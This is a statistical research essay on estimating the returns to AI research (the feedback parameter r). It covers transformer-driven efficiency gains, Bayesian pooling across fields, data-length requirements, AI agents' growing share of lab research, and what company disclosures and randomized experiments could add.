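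The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's benefit at a given date, after allowing for a steady trend. If that benefit grew with model size, their formula could count some of the growth as part of the trend. They also note that they did not adjust for how much text models could process at once, which may hide some of the transformer's benefit.

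The larger share relies on a long extrapolation from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues held performance at 10^16 operations fixed and made the gap between the two designs' scaling exponents 25% smaller or larger. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. With research input growing threefold a year, r would range from 0.51 to 0.87. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the figure in the current paper. The share from scale-dependent changes is more stable, at close to 90% in both versions.

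### The feedback parameter with and without a major change

The estimate of r depends heavily on the transformer. By Gundlach and colleagues' central figures, efficiency grew at 0.74 a year between 2012 and 2023, which gives an r of 0.67. Without the transformer's 352-fold gain, growth would have been 0.21 a year and r 0.19. Removing the Chinchilla gain as well would lower r to 0.08.

The estimate from Ho and colleagues gives a smaller difference over the full period, but a major change has more effect over a shorter period. The next table subtracts the transformer's contribution from their average growth rate of 1.04 a year to get the background rate, then adds the whole gain to periods of different lengths.

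| Transformer gain | r without it | r, 11 years with it | r, 5 years with it | r, 3 years with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.21 |
| 7.2-fold | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.38 |
| 45.7-fold | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.33 | 1.79 |

In every row, a three-year record would put r above 1 if it included the transformer and below 1 if it did not. The roughly three years of staff and computation records from AI companies include the arrival of reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in training computation, although reasoning models cost much more to run. A tenfold gain within three years adds 0.70 to r.

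The long-run average should include major changes if research keeps producing them at the same rate. To see how precisely eleven years can measure that average, suppose that gains arrive independently at random times and that x is the size of each gain on a log scale. The standard error of the total is then roughly the square root of the sum of x^2. The effective number of gains, meaning the number of equal-sized gains that would leave the same proportional error, is

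effective number = (sum of x)^2 / (sum of x^2)

The proportional error is one divided by the square root of this number. The table applies the formula to both studies, treating all gains except those from the transformer and Chinchilla as too small and numerous to add noise. In the study by Ho and colleagues, only the transformer counts as a large gain.

| Assumed gains, 2012–2023 | Transformer's share | Effective number of gains | r | Standard error of r |
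|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 72% | 1.8 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a 12-fold gain from better data | 55% | 3.1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Ho and colleagues | 20% | 26 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

These standard errors leave out the measurement problems in earlier sections. They are also rough, because one or two large events are too few to estimate how often they occur. Even so, the difference between 0.50 and 0.19 is large. If the transformer supplied most of the progress, eleven years of data could not show whether r is above or below 1, even with perfect records of efficiency and research input. In the middle row, adding many small gains raises r but does not reduce the uncertainty from the large ones.

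The long-run average may be the wrong measure for a future in which AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, holding computation at 10^18 operations lengthens the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to 13, which would reduce r from 1.08 to 0.58. Forethought spreads a 155-fold gain over 2017–2025. The same gain gave an r of 0.42 when dated to 2012–2023, and nearly all of it still comes from the transformer.

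Forethought warns against simply lowering forecasts in response. More computation may make new kinds of improvement possible, so the past may be a poor guide in either direction. Forethought also argues that the share from scale-dependent changes could be even higher, because Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text. Forethought cites studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, which grew with computation.

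### Whether many small gains add up to a smooth trend

The opposing view is that researchers make many modest improvements that add up to steady, predictable progress. Ho and colleagues found some support for this when they split their data at each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared progress before and after. Progress was slightly faster after most of the cutoffs, and much faster only after the start of 2017. If the transformer had been the main source of progress, one would expect a slowdown after it arrived, but they found no clear sign of one. They caution that the test had little statistical power.

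A single large change can also produce a smooth trend. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale and developers keep using more computation, measured efficiency rises every year without any new discovery. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers. Their calculation assumes that computation grows about fourfold a year, so the smooth trend comes from steady investment in chips.

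The best evidence for gradual progress concerns training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs from 2019–2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 operations. They measured performance on ten fairly easy tests. Better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. Comparing the 2019 combination directly with the 2025 one gave a yearly improvement of 1.57-fold, which implies an r of 0.41 with inputs growing threefold a year.

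This period begins after the transformer was introduced, so the result shows that substantial progress can continue without another change that large. The result also covers improvements in data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Epoch AI argues that better data may explain why AI capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain with scale-dependent algorithms.

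However, progress was uneven even in these experiments. One newer text collection performed much worse than the one from 2019, perhaps because its scientific papers, code and legal documents did not help on the tests. Patel and Han also expect careful data filtering to matter less for large models. Small gains do not always multiply when combined. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, they got a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, while multiplying the separate effects would have given a 21.7-fold gain.

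The studies suggest that data improves fairly gradually, while model design improves in larger steps. The transformer's exact share of the improvement is uncertain, but treating the whole record as a steady trend would make estimates of r look more precise than they are.

### Data that could tell the two views apart

A dated list of improvements, with the size of each, would allow a direct test of whether those sizes have heavy tails. If all the gains are modest, the largest one's share of the total should fall by almost half when the list doubles. If the sizes have heavy tails with an alpha of 1.5, the list would have to be about eight times as long to halve that share. The list would need to include failed and minor changes as well as famous ones, because a list of only breakthroughs would make progress look concentrated even if it weren't.

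The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, provides such a list. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a fall from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes in January 2025. The record stayed near 3 minutes until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months. Many separate changes contributed, at a very uneven pace.

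The evaluation group METR (2026) has sorted these records by how deep each idea was and where it came from. They include both inventions, such as a new optimizer, and routine changes, such as a software upgrade. In a separate study, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. Records of effort for each gain would show whether large improvements took proportionally more work. If they did, dividing gains by effort would remove some of the unevenness, and r would be less uncertain than the efficiency series suggests.

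The speedrun cannot settle the question for leading AI models. It uses one small model, so it misses effects that depend on scale, as *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* points out. Contestants can also exploit features of the benchmark. A better experiment would train each year's best design, including LSTMs, at several levels of computation up to at least 10^21 operations. If most of the gains came from a few scale-dependent changes, progress at any fixed level would be slow between those changes, and the transformer's lead over LSTMs would keep widening as computation increased. If most came from many small improvements, efficiency at each level would rise in most years.

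## Pooling fields and using prior information

Most AI fields have only one measured growth rate, which researchers can supplement with estimates from neighboring fields and prior beliefs about the constants in the Jones law. Both can narrow the range for r, but partly through assumptions that researchers cannot test with the data.

### One observation and four unknowns

The version of the Jones law that Erdil and colleagues applied to these fields has four unknown constants, including one for random noise, so many combinations of values fit a single growth rate equally well. Bayesian inference gives each combination a weight:

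posterior weight = prior weight × likelihood

The likelihood of a combination of parameter values is the probability of the observed growth if those values were true. Combinations that fit the data badly lose weight, but those that fit equally well keep the relative weights they had in the prior. Under balanced growth, for example, pairs of lambda and beta with the same ratio fit equally well, so only the prior can make one pair more probable than another.

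Erdil and colleagues gave lambda and beta separate half-Cauchy priors, which allow only positive values and have very heavy tails. A share q of the probability lies below tan(πq/2), so each prior has a median of 1 and a 90% range of 0.078 to 12.7. Their ratio, r, also has a median of 1, so before any data are used, r is as likely to be above 1 as below it. The 90% range for r is 0.027 to 37.5.

The upper limit of the prior range is about 1,400 times the lower one. A single growth rate reduces that ratio to three for computer vision and to between 5 and 13 for the other three fields. The separate exponents remain poorly known. For computer vision, beta could still be anywhere from 0.22 to 4.05 and lambda from 0.29 to 6.0.

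### Where the narrowing comes from

Much of this precision depends on an assumption about how fast each field was progressing at the start. One average growth rate is not enough to tell whether efficiency rose quickly because returns to research are high or because the field began with many easy discoveries.

Erdil and colleagues dealt with this by choosing a time scale that makes balanced growth the typical outcome. Let h be the field's initial growth rate divided by its balanced rate, r g_I. They gave h a prior that is half-Cauchy when beta is at least 1, with an adjustment for lower values. If efficiency starts at 1 and there is no noise, the Jones law then gives, after T years,

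A^beta = 1 + h (e^(lambda g_I T) - 1)

When h is 1, this simplifies to A = e^(r g_I T), so r equals the growth-rate ratio. For other values of h, once research input has grown a great deal,

r ≈ g_A/g_I - ln(h)/(beta g_I T)

The starting pace therefore matters less when research input has grown more. Over the period studied, the number of authors grew about 590-fold in computer vision and about sixfold in reinforcement learning. The table uses the exact equation with beta set to 1. Its first and last rows correspond to the limits of the 90% prior range for h.

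| Starting pace relative to balanced growth (h) | r, computer vision | r, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.079 | 1.85 | 3.03 |
| 0.2 | 1.70 | 2.52 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| 12.7 | 1.05 | 0.51 |

For reinforcement learning, the range of 0.51 to 3.03 is close to the published interval of 0.46 to 3.67. Uncertainty about the starting pace could account for most of that interval. Using the same data, a researcher who believed the field began at five times its balanced pace would estimate r to be below 1.

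Erdil and colleagues warn that the time scale significantly affects the results. When progress is much slower than the time scale implies, their method tends to attribute part of the shortfall to diminishing returns, which lowers r. This may help explain why their median for linear programming is 1.08, although the growth-rate ratio is 1.51. For computer vision, the two figures are almost identical.

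The result also depends on the form of the model. Erdil and colleagues assumed bell-curve noise with no sudden jumps for these fields, but not for the chess program.

Knowing one constant more precisely can make r less certain. If lambda were known to be 0.4, close to the chess estimate, beta would also have to be low to match the growth in computer vision. The effect of the starting pace would then last longer, and r could be anywhere from 0.74 to 5.6 for the same range of h. The wide prior on lambda hides some of this uncertainty because it gives substantial weight to high values.

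### Partial pooling

If several fields have similar returns to research, an estimate for one is evidence about the others. Full pooling assumes that r is identical in every field and averages the estimates. Partial pooling assumes that the fields' true values scatter around a common average and moves each estimate towards that average, with noisier estimates moving further.

Let y_i be the estimated logarithm of r in field i, s_i its standard error, and tau the standard deviation of the true values across fields. The common average and its variance are

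average = sum of w_i y_i / sum of w_i, where w_i = 1/(s_i^2 + tau^2)

variance of the average = 1 / sum of w_i

The partially pooled estimate for each field is

b_i y_i + (1 - b_i) × average, where b_i = tau^2/(s_i^2 + tau^2)

A precise estimate has a b close to 1 and barely moves, whereas a noisy one moves most of the way to the average.

The three credible intervals from Ho and Whitfill provide an example. The midpoint of each interval on a log scale gives y, and the width of the interval gives s, assuming the logarithm of r is normally distributed. In the next table, tau is 0.3, which means a field's r typically differs from the average by a factor of about 1.35.

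| Field | r on its own (90% interval) | Weight on own data (b) | r after partial pooling (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.23 (0.73–2.09) | 0.47 | 1.32 (0.85–2.05) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.01 (0.38–2.71) | 0.20 | 1.31 (0.74–2.34) |
| Language models | 1.85 (1.07–3.21) | 0.45 | 1.59 (1.01–2.49) |

Pooling changes the reinforcement learning estimate most because it is the noisiest. The estimate's midpoint of 1.01 is below Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of at least 1.2, which shows that the normal approximation is imperfect. Using 1.2 instead would raise the fully pooled average only from 1.42 to 1.46.

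The assumed value of tau has a much larger effect:

| tau | Average r (90% interval) | 90% interval for a new field | Probability that r is above 1 in a new field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pooling) | 1.42 (1.00–2.03) | 1.00–2.03 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 1.40 (0.88–2.24) | 0.71–2.77 | 79% |
| 0.6 | 1.37 (0.69–2.73) | 0.41–4.56 | 67% |
| 1.0 | 1.35 (0.48–3.78) | 0.19–9.4 | 60% |

For a new field, the average barely changes, but the probability of acceleration falls from 95% to 60%. The figures for a new field are more relevant to a future in which AI does all the research, because that research may differ from work in any of the three existing fields.

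### Whether the fields are exchangeable

Partial pooling requires the fields to be exchangeable, meaning that a researcher who hasn't seen the estimates has no reason to expect a higher r in one field than in another. The values of r can still differ between fields.

Computer vision and language modeling are reasonable candidates for pooling. Both rely on deep learning and run on similar chips, and researchers in each field borrow designs from the other. Reinforcement learning is less similar, because its efficiency figure counts trials instead of computation. The chess program differs even more, because it is a single piece of software and its research input is a count of tests instead of authors or papers.

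Including chess would change the pooled estimate considerably because chess has the smallest standard error. Under full pooling, chess would receive 59% of the weight and lower the average r from 1.42 to 1.03. With tau at 0.3, it would receive 40% of the weight and lower the average from 1.40 to 1.14. The probability that r is above 1 in a new field would fall from 79% to 63%.

Chess has by far the best record of any software field studied, and leaving it out because its r is low would bias the average upward. But its small standard error measures only how precisely researchers estimated r for chess, not how much we can learn about AI from chess. A sensible compromise would be to use a larger tau for chess than for the AI fields, although its size would be a matter of judgment.

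### Errors that the fields share

The pooling formulas assume that errors in the three estimates are independent, which is unlikely. All three input series come from the OpenAlex database and count published work, so they miss unpublished research at AI companies. The counts for vision and language include only work that the database labels "deep learning". If OpenAlex applied that label more generously over time, research input in both fields would appear to grow faster than it did, and both estimates of r would be too low.

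The vision and language efficiency estimates share two researchers, and both infer progress from a statistical model of performance. The estimates of r for all three fields also rest on similar assumptions about the field's starting pace, and all three would be too high if the fields began with unusually easy discoveries.

If the errors in the logarithms had a correlation of 0.5, the fully pooled interval would widen from 1.00–2.03 to 0.87–2.33, and the probability that the common r is above 1 would fall from 95% to 88%. With tau at 0.3, the interval for a new field would run from 0.65 to 3.0.

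Adding more fields measured in the same way would help only a little. If each field's estimate had a standard error of 0.33 and a correlation of 0.5 with the others, the average of three fields would have a standard error of 0.27, and the average of an unlimited number would still have one of 0.23. Adding a single field with a different kind of input measure, such as company records, could improve the estimate more than adding many fields measured by author counts.

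### Estimating how much fields differ

Researchers could try to estimate tau from the data instead of assuming it. The usual approach compares the scatter of the estimates with the scatter that measurement error alone would produce:

Q = sum of (y_i - average)^2 / s_i^2

With three fields, Q would average 2 if r were the same in every field. Its actual value is 1.14, so the best simple estimate of tau is zero. But the 90% interval for tau runs from 0 to about 1.3, and at the upper limit a field's r would typically differ from the average by a factor of 3.6. The data are too limited to show that the fields are alike, so the zero estimate does not justify full pooling.

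Adding chess, SAT solvers and linear programming gives a tau of about 0.32, which supports the value in the example. But the interval still runs from 0 to about 0.9. These fields are also the least like AI, so the differences among them may be weak evidence of how much AI fields differ from one another.

With so few fields, tau needs its own prior. A full Bayesian analysis would average the results over plausible values of tau. Its interval for a new field would usually be wider than the interval for a tau of exactly 0.3, because it would give some weight to much larger values.

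### Priors from other industries

Evidence about other technologies could supply a prior for the average r. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research productivity was falling across a range of industries, products and firms. For example, doubling computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Research productivity can fall even when r is high. Chip density has doubled about every two years, a growth rate of 0.35 a year. Research input rose 18-fold over 43 years, a growth rate of 0.07 a year, so the ratio of the two growth rates is about 5. The online appendix by Bloom and colleagues gives a similar figure for chips and much lower ones for crops. In the table, beta comes from one of the appendix's alternative wage adjustments and lambda is 1, so r is 1/beta.

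| Technology | beta | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chip density | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Semiconductor productivity | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Sales of individual firms | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| US agriculture | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| US economy | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Wheat yields | 5.7 | 0.18 |
| Corn yields | 6.4 | 0.16 |

These values span a factor of about 30, partly because the measures of progress differ. Measuring a technology by the square of A instead of A would double both its growth rate and r. Bushels per acre and transistors per chip have no common scale, so their values of r are not directly comparable. Even for one crop, r depends on which research spending is counted. A broader measure of spending for corn lowers beta to 3.8 and raises r to 0.26.

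The input also differs from the one in an AI feedback loop. Chan and colleagues point out that research spending pays for equipment as well as people, so r is higher than it would be if only labor increased. They also note that tests of these models have involved growth of a few percent a year, far slower than growth in AI efficiency or research input.

Studies of whole economies give another possible prior. Erdil and colleagues describe two meta-analyses by Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira. One found weakly diminishing returns to the existing stock of ideas, and the other found fairly strong diminishing returns to research input. In the Jones law, these findings suggest a small beta and a lambda well below 1. They do not determine r, the ratio of lambda to beta, which can still be large or small. If lambda were 0.3, r would be 1.5 with a beta of 0.2 but 0.75 with a beta of 0.4.

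Besiroglu and colleagues collected individual estimates from this literature. The exponent on labor ranges from 0.10 to 0.85, and the exponent on existing knowledge, which equals 1 - beta, ranges from 0.02 to 1.44. The top of the second range implies a negative beta. To illustrate economic growth, they chose 0.4 for labor and 0.5 for knowledge, which imply an r of 0.8.

A prior based on software would seem closer to AI. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, takes its lambda of about 0.4 from the chess study. But its overall return of 1.25 comes from several software fields, including computer vision, and is well above the chess program's r of 0.825. Dividing 0.4 by 1.25 gives a beta of 0.32. *GATE* then reduces lambda to 0.14 because it measures research input by spending and assumes that 1% more spending adds only about 0.35% more effective labor.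 This lowers the ratio of lambda to beta from 1.25 to 0.44. A prior taken from *GATE* could therefore be above or below 1, depending on whether research input is measured by effective labor or by spending.

### How the prior changes the answer

The next table combines several of these priors with the three AI fields and gives the resulting probability, as a percentage, that r is above 1 in a new AI field. It keeps tau at 0.3 and assumes independent errors. Each prior describes the logarithm of the average r. A loose prior has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its 90% range extends from less than half the central value to more than twice it. A tight prior has a standard deviation of 0.25.

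| Source of the prior | Central r | Loose prior | Tight prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.40 | 53% | 15% |
| Illustration in Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.80 | 70% | 52% |
| Chess program | 0.825 | 70% | 54% |
| Software return in *GATE* | 1.25 | 79% | 78% |
| Computer chip density | 5.0 | 95% | Over 99% |

Without an informative prior, the probability is 79%. With the loose priors, the AI data have a substantial effect, but the probability still ranges from 53% to 95%. With the tight priors, the probability depends largely on the choice of comparison.

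A prior based on several industries is much weaker. With one r each for chip density, the US economy, firm sales, corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, the typical value is 0.48, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 on the log scale. Combining this prior with the AI data gives a probability of 76%, close to the result without an informative prior. The industries differ so much that their average is a poor guide to any other industry. Justifying a tight prior based on only one of them would require a convincing reason to think that AI resembles that industry more than the others.

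The *GATE* row also counts some evidence twice, because the return of 1.25 and the AI data both rely on the same growth rate for computer vision. Using that return as a prior makes the estimate look more certain without adding much information.

### For and against informative priors

The case for informative priors is that wide priors also contain assumptions, some of them implausible. A half-Cauchy prior gives a 50% chance that lambda is above 1, although economists often expect a lower value. After updating on the data, the median lambda for computer vision is still 1.41. The data are too limited to correct a prior that leaves out the reasons for expecting a lower value.

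Critics can reply that the strongest prior knowledge helps least in estimating r, the ratio of lambda to beta. There are good arguments that lambda is below 1, but none as strong that r is above or below 1. A tight prior on r would therefore rest on a judgment about which past technology AI resembles, and readers could mistake the resulting interval for one estimated from AI data.

Erdil and colleagues recommend fairly uninformative priors unless there are good independent reasons for narrower ones. They warn against letting knowledge of the data influence the prior, because the analysis would then count the same evidence twice. This is hard to avoid for AI, since anyone choosing a prior today has probably already seen the published estimates of r. Erdil and colleagues suggest it may be more principled to start with a wide prior even when independent reasons exist, and add those reasons as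 explicit evidence.

That approach is better here because it lets readers remove any piece of evidence they reject. An informative prior for lambda is reasonable if the analysis also allows for an unknown starting pace. For r, a wide prior is easier to defend, with results from narrower priors reported alongside it.

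## How many more years of data would narrow the range

More years of data would narrow the range for r, but how quickly depends on whether the effects of an unusually good or bad year last. If efficiency returns to its trend afterward, a few more years of data would help a great deal. If the effects are permanent, it could take decades to tell whether r is above or below 1, even with perfect measurements.

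### How precision grows with time

Suppose that log efficiency follows a fixed straight line, and that each reading misses the line by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of m. With f evenly spaced readings a year over T years, the standard error of the growth rate is about

s = m sqrt(12/(f T^3))

The error in the slope of the fitted line falls as T^(-3/2), where T is the length of the record, so doubling the record divides the error by about 2.8. More frequent readings also help, because each one adds independent information about the line.

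Progress may instead wander. Efficiency then grows each year by g plus a random amount e, and the next year's growth starts from wherever efficiency has reached:

ln A_next = ln A + g + e

The standard deviation of e is the yearly volatility, sigma. The estimated growth rate is g plus the average of T random amounts, so its standard error is

s = sigma/sqrt(T)

Doubling the length of the record makes the estimate only 1.4 times as precise. Taking more frequent readings over the same period does not help, because the average growth rate depends only on the first and last values. The economist Robert Merton made the same point about the stock market in 1980. More frequent prices improve an estimate of its volatility, but only a longer history improves an estimate of its average return.

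The table compares the standard errors for yearly readings, with m at 0.3 and sigma at 0.5.

| Years of data | Fixed trend | Wandering progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.004 | 0.08 |

Over ten years, switching to monthly readings would reduce the error from 0.033 to 0.0095 if progress follows a fixed trend, but would leave the error at 0.16 if progress wanders.

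Luck probably has some lasting effect on AI progress, because researchers keep a better algorithm once they find it. A lucky discovery raises efficiency in that year and in later years.

### How long it would take to exclude an r of 1

Suppose both series wander. Efficiency grows at 1.0 a year with a volatility of 0.5, and research input grows at 0.8 with a volatility of 0.3. If the two are independent, the standard error of the logarithm of r is

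s = sqrt((0.5/1.0)^2 + (0.3/0.8)^2)/sqrt(T) = 0.625/sqrt(T)

A test at the 95% level excludes an r of 1 if the estimate of ln r is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing the test, the true ln r must be 2.80 standard errors from zero. The number of years needed is therefore

T = (2.80 × 0.625/ln r)^2

Distinguishing a true r of 2 from 1 takes about 6 years of data, while an r of 1.5 takes about 19 and an r of 1.2 about 92. Values below 1 take as long as their reciprocals, so an r of 0.5 also takes about 6 years. These figures assume that the researcher knows the volatilities. Estimating them from the same data would raise the 6 years to about 9 and the 19 to about 21.

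The volatilities are assumptions, and the waiting time depends on their squares:

| Efficiency volatility | Input volatility | Years if r is 2 | Years if r is 1.5 | Years if r is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.1 | 12 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 19 | 92 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 19 | 54 | 269 |
| 1.8 | 0.3 | 55 | 161 | 798 |

Estimates of the transformer's gain give a rough idea of which rows are realistic. One 7.2-fold gain in eleven years, the size Ho and colleagues estimated, would by itself imply a volatility of about 0.6. The 352-fold gain estimated by Gundlach and colleagues would imply about 1.8. Heavy tails would further increase the number of years of data needed.

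The wait might also be shorter, because under the Jones law, efficiency that has risen above its growth path then grows more slowly, which offsets some of the effect of luck. If half of any gap closed each year, and researchers measured input exactly, an r of 1.5 would need about 7 yearly readings and an r of 1.2 about 13. But confirming that gaps close at this rate would take 30 or more yearly readings, so an answer after 13 years would rely on an untested assumption.

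If AI took over all the research, the value of r would become clear much sooner. With beta at 1, r at 1.2 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 31 months. But this evidence would arrive during the acceleration, and Chan and colleagues argue that governments need to prepare in advance. Estimating r beforehand from growth rates alone would still require the long waits.

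### When new years are not comparable with old ones

The calculation also assumes that r and both growth rates stay constant, which is doubtful now that AI does part of the research. The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research computation going to coding systems is a sign of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents in its research organization worked less total time than people until June 2026. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

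It is unclear how much research input this represents. Suppose agents went from doing 1 workday of work per human workday to doing 3.1. If an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's, total labor roughly doubled within a few months, from 2.0 to 4.1 workdays per human workday. If it is worth a tenth as much, total labor rose by only 19%. OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities and that progress probably won't keep pace with such measures.

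A sudden change in research input can help to estimate r, because input then departs from its old trend. How quickly efficiency growth responds also gives information about lambda and beta separately, which data from balanced growth do not.

Suppose that lambda is 0.8 and beta is 0.64, so r is 1.25 throughout. Efficiency grows at 1.0 a year and research input at 0.8. AI then raises the growth rate of research input to 1.6, while the number of human researchers keeps growing at 0.8. Without random shocks, the Jones law gives these average growth rates:

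| Period | Efficiency growth | Ratio using all input | Ratio using people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| First year after | 1.30 | 0.81 | 1.63 |
| Second year after | 1.73 | 1.08 | 2.17 |
| Third year after | 1.92 | 1.20 | 2.40 |

A researcher who measured all the input correctly but assumed balanced growth would wrongly conclude in the first year that r had fallen below 1. One who counted only people would mistakenly find that r almost doubled over three years.

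Fitting the full Jones law would avoid the first mistake, but it would need more than one break. If lambda and beta were half as large, with the same ratio, log efficiency would rise by 2.60 over the first two years instead of 3.03. With a volatility of 0.5, random shocks over two years would typically add up to about 0.71, more than the 0.43 difference. Several breaks, or one that affected many fields at different times, would give a better chance of telling the two cases apart.

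Knowing when the trend changed would also help narrow the range. For Anthropic's models, *Over eight months of progress in two* reports two estimates that differ only in where the trend changes. If the faster trend begins with Claude Opus 4.5, the growth rate of capability rises 1.86-fold. If it begins with Opus 4.6, the next major version, the rate rises 4.28-fold. The second estimate uses a shorter, later stretch of data, so Claude Mythos Preview's high score affects it more.

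An outside assessment by METR puts the increase closer to the lower figure. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other choices of analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

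If the break is real, an estimate that includes the older years mixes two different periods. Without those years, researchers would have about one year of data, and with the volatilities assumed above, the 95% interval would run from 0.3 to 3.4 times the estimate of r. The recent data are still more relevant, because the question is what happens when AI does the research, and even a precise estimate from a long record of human research might not answer it.

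### What company records would add

Companies already hold much of the data that outsiders have to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would like companies to publish. The last column of the table shows how each item would improve an estimate of r.

| Quantity | What is public now | What companies could publish | Benefit for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Uncertain estimates for models since 2024 | Computation for each new model, including post-training | Fewer errors in efficiency growth |
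| Research staff | Mostly total headcount | Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately | Excludes sales and other staff |
| Computation for experiments | An estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 | Spending by research area over time | Shows the growth and weight of this input |
| Computation for AI researchers | Almost no spending data | Spending by research area over time | Includes a fast-growing input |
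| Total research spending | Estimates for some companies, but no series over time | Yearly totals with the company's own price index | Provides a second measure of input growth |

Better records would reduce random error only modestly. Suppose outsiders typically misjudge the efficiency of the first and last models in a four-year record by a factor of two. With the assumed volatilities, an estimate of 1.2 would have a 95% interval from 0.55 to 2.6. Exact records would narrow the interval to 0.65 to 2.2, about as much as another 1.7 years of data would. The remaining uncertainty comes from random variation in progress itself.

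Removing systematic errors would help more than adding years of data, which cannot remove them. Analysts could use a company's own staff records, for example, to separate researchers from other staff immediately.

The disclosures of September 2026 supply some of the data needed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents and how computation is allocated. OpenAI gave figures on agent use, experiments and coding. By mid-August, its median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of computation a day at public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. These figures show that an important input is growing, but estimating r also requires each input's share of spending and a matching series for efficiency.

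OpenAI also reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record high in August 2026, but it has tracked this measure only since January 2025. The measure reflects research activity more directly than headcount does, although the company's available computation had also grown.

Efficiency data have improved too. In December 2026, Kaplan published a curve showing the loss of Anthropic's models after pretraining (the main training run), in response to a similar series from OpenAI. Each company measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes are comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). This matters less for estimating r than for ranking companies, because a growth rate depends on the slope. To use either series, outsiders would also need each model's training computation.

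A data series based only on loss before post-training would also miss a large part of recent progress. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. If this index has the same scale as Epoch AI's, Cunningham and colleagues' conversion equates the ten-point gain with a 4.7-fold increase in training computation.

Outsiders can check some company claims against public code. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding system, merged code requiring very high effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and 8% a year later. Such records avoid relying on staff opinions, but more code does not mean proportionally more research. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged code per contributor. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's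 total output, under standard economic assumptions and if code quality had not changed, but notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion.

Independent evaluators could use confidential data, but readers might still be unable to check their results. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and reviewed figures on computation, headcount and AI use, which are among the main data needed to estimate r. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help competitors.

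Publishing industry totals could reduce this conflict. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with results combined across companies, and suggests including the distribution of computation and the share of research spending that goes to capital. Totals would suit estimates of r in one respect, because a single company's efficiency gains partly reflect ideas borrowed from other companies. However, a few companies would account for most of the total, and their shared history would still provide only one observation of each year.

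### Randomized experiments

Researchers can change research input in an experiment instead of waiting for it to vary. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computation budgets to researchers and comparing how much progress they make. Randomization would address the problem that promising work attracts more effort.

The number of teams matters more here than the number of years. Suppose that doubling a team's computation raises its progress by 41%, and that the logarithm of progress otherwise varies between teams with a standard deviation of 0.8. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would require about 84 teams with the usual computation budget and 84 with twice that budget. If the second group had four times the usual budget instead, about 21 teams in each group would be enough.

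Such a trial would estimate the immediate return to extra input, which corresponds to lambda, but would reveal little about beta, because a few months of work would hardly change how difficult new ideas are to find. Teams in the same company also share discoveries, so teams with smaller budgets could benefit from the work of better-funded teams, making the effect look too small. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that experiments could still rest on flawed models, and that few organizations can afford to test ideas at the scale of leading AI systems.

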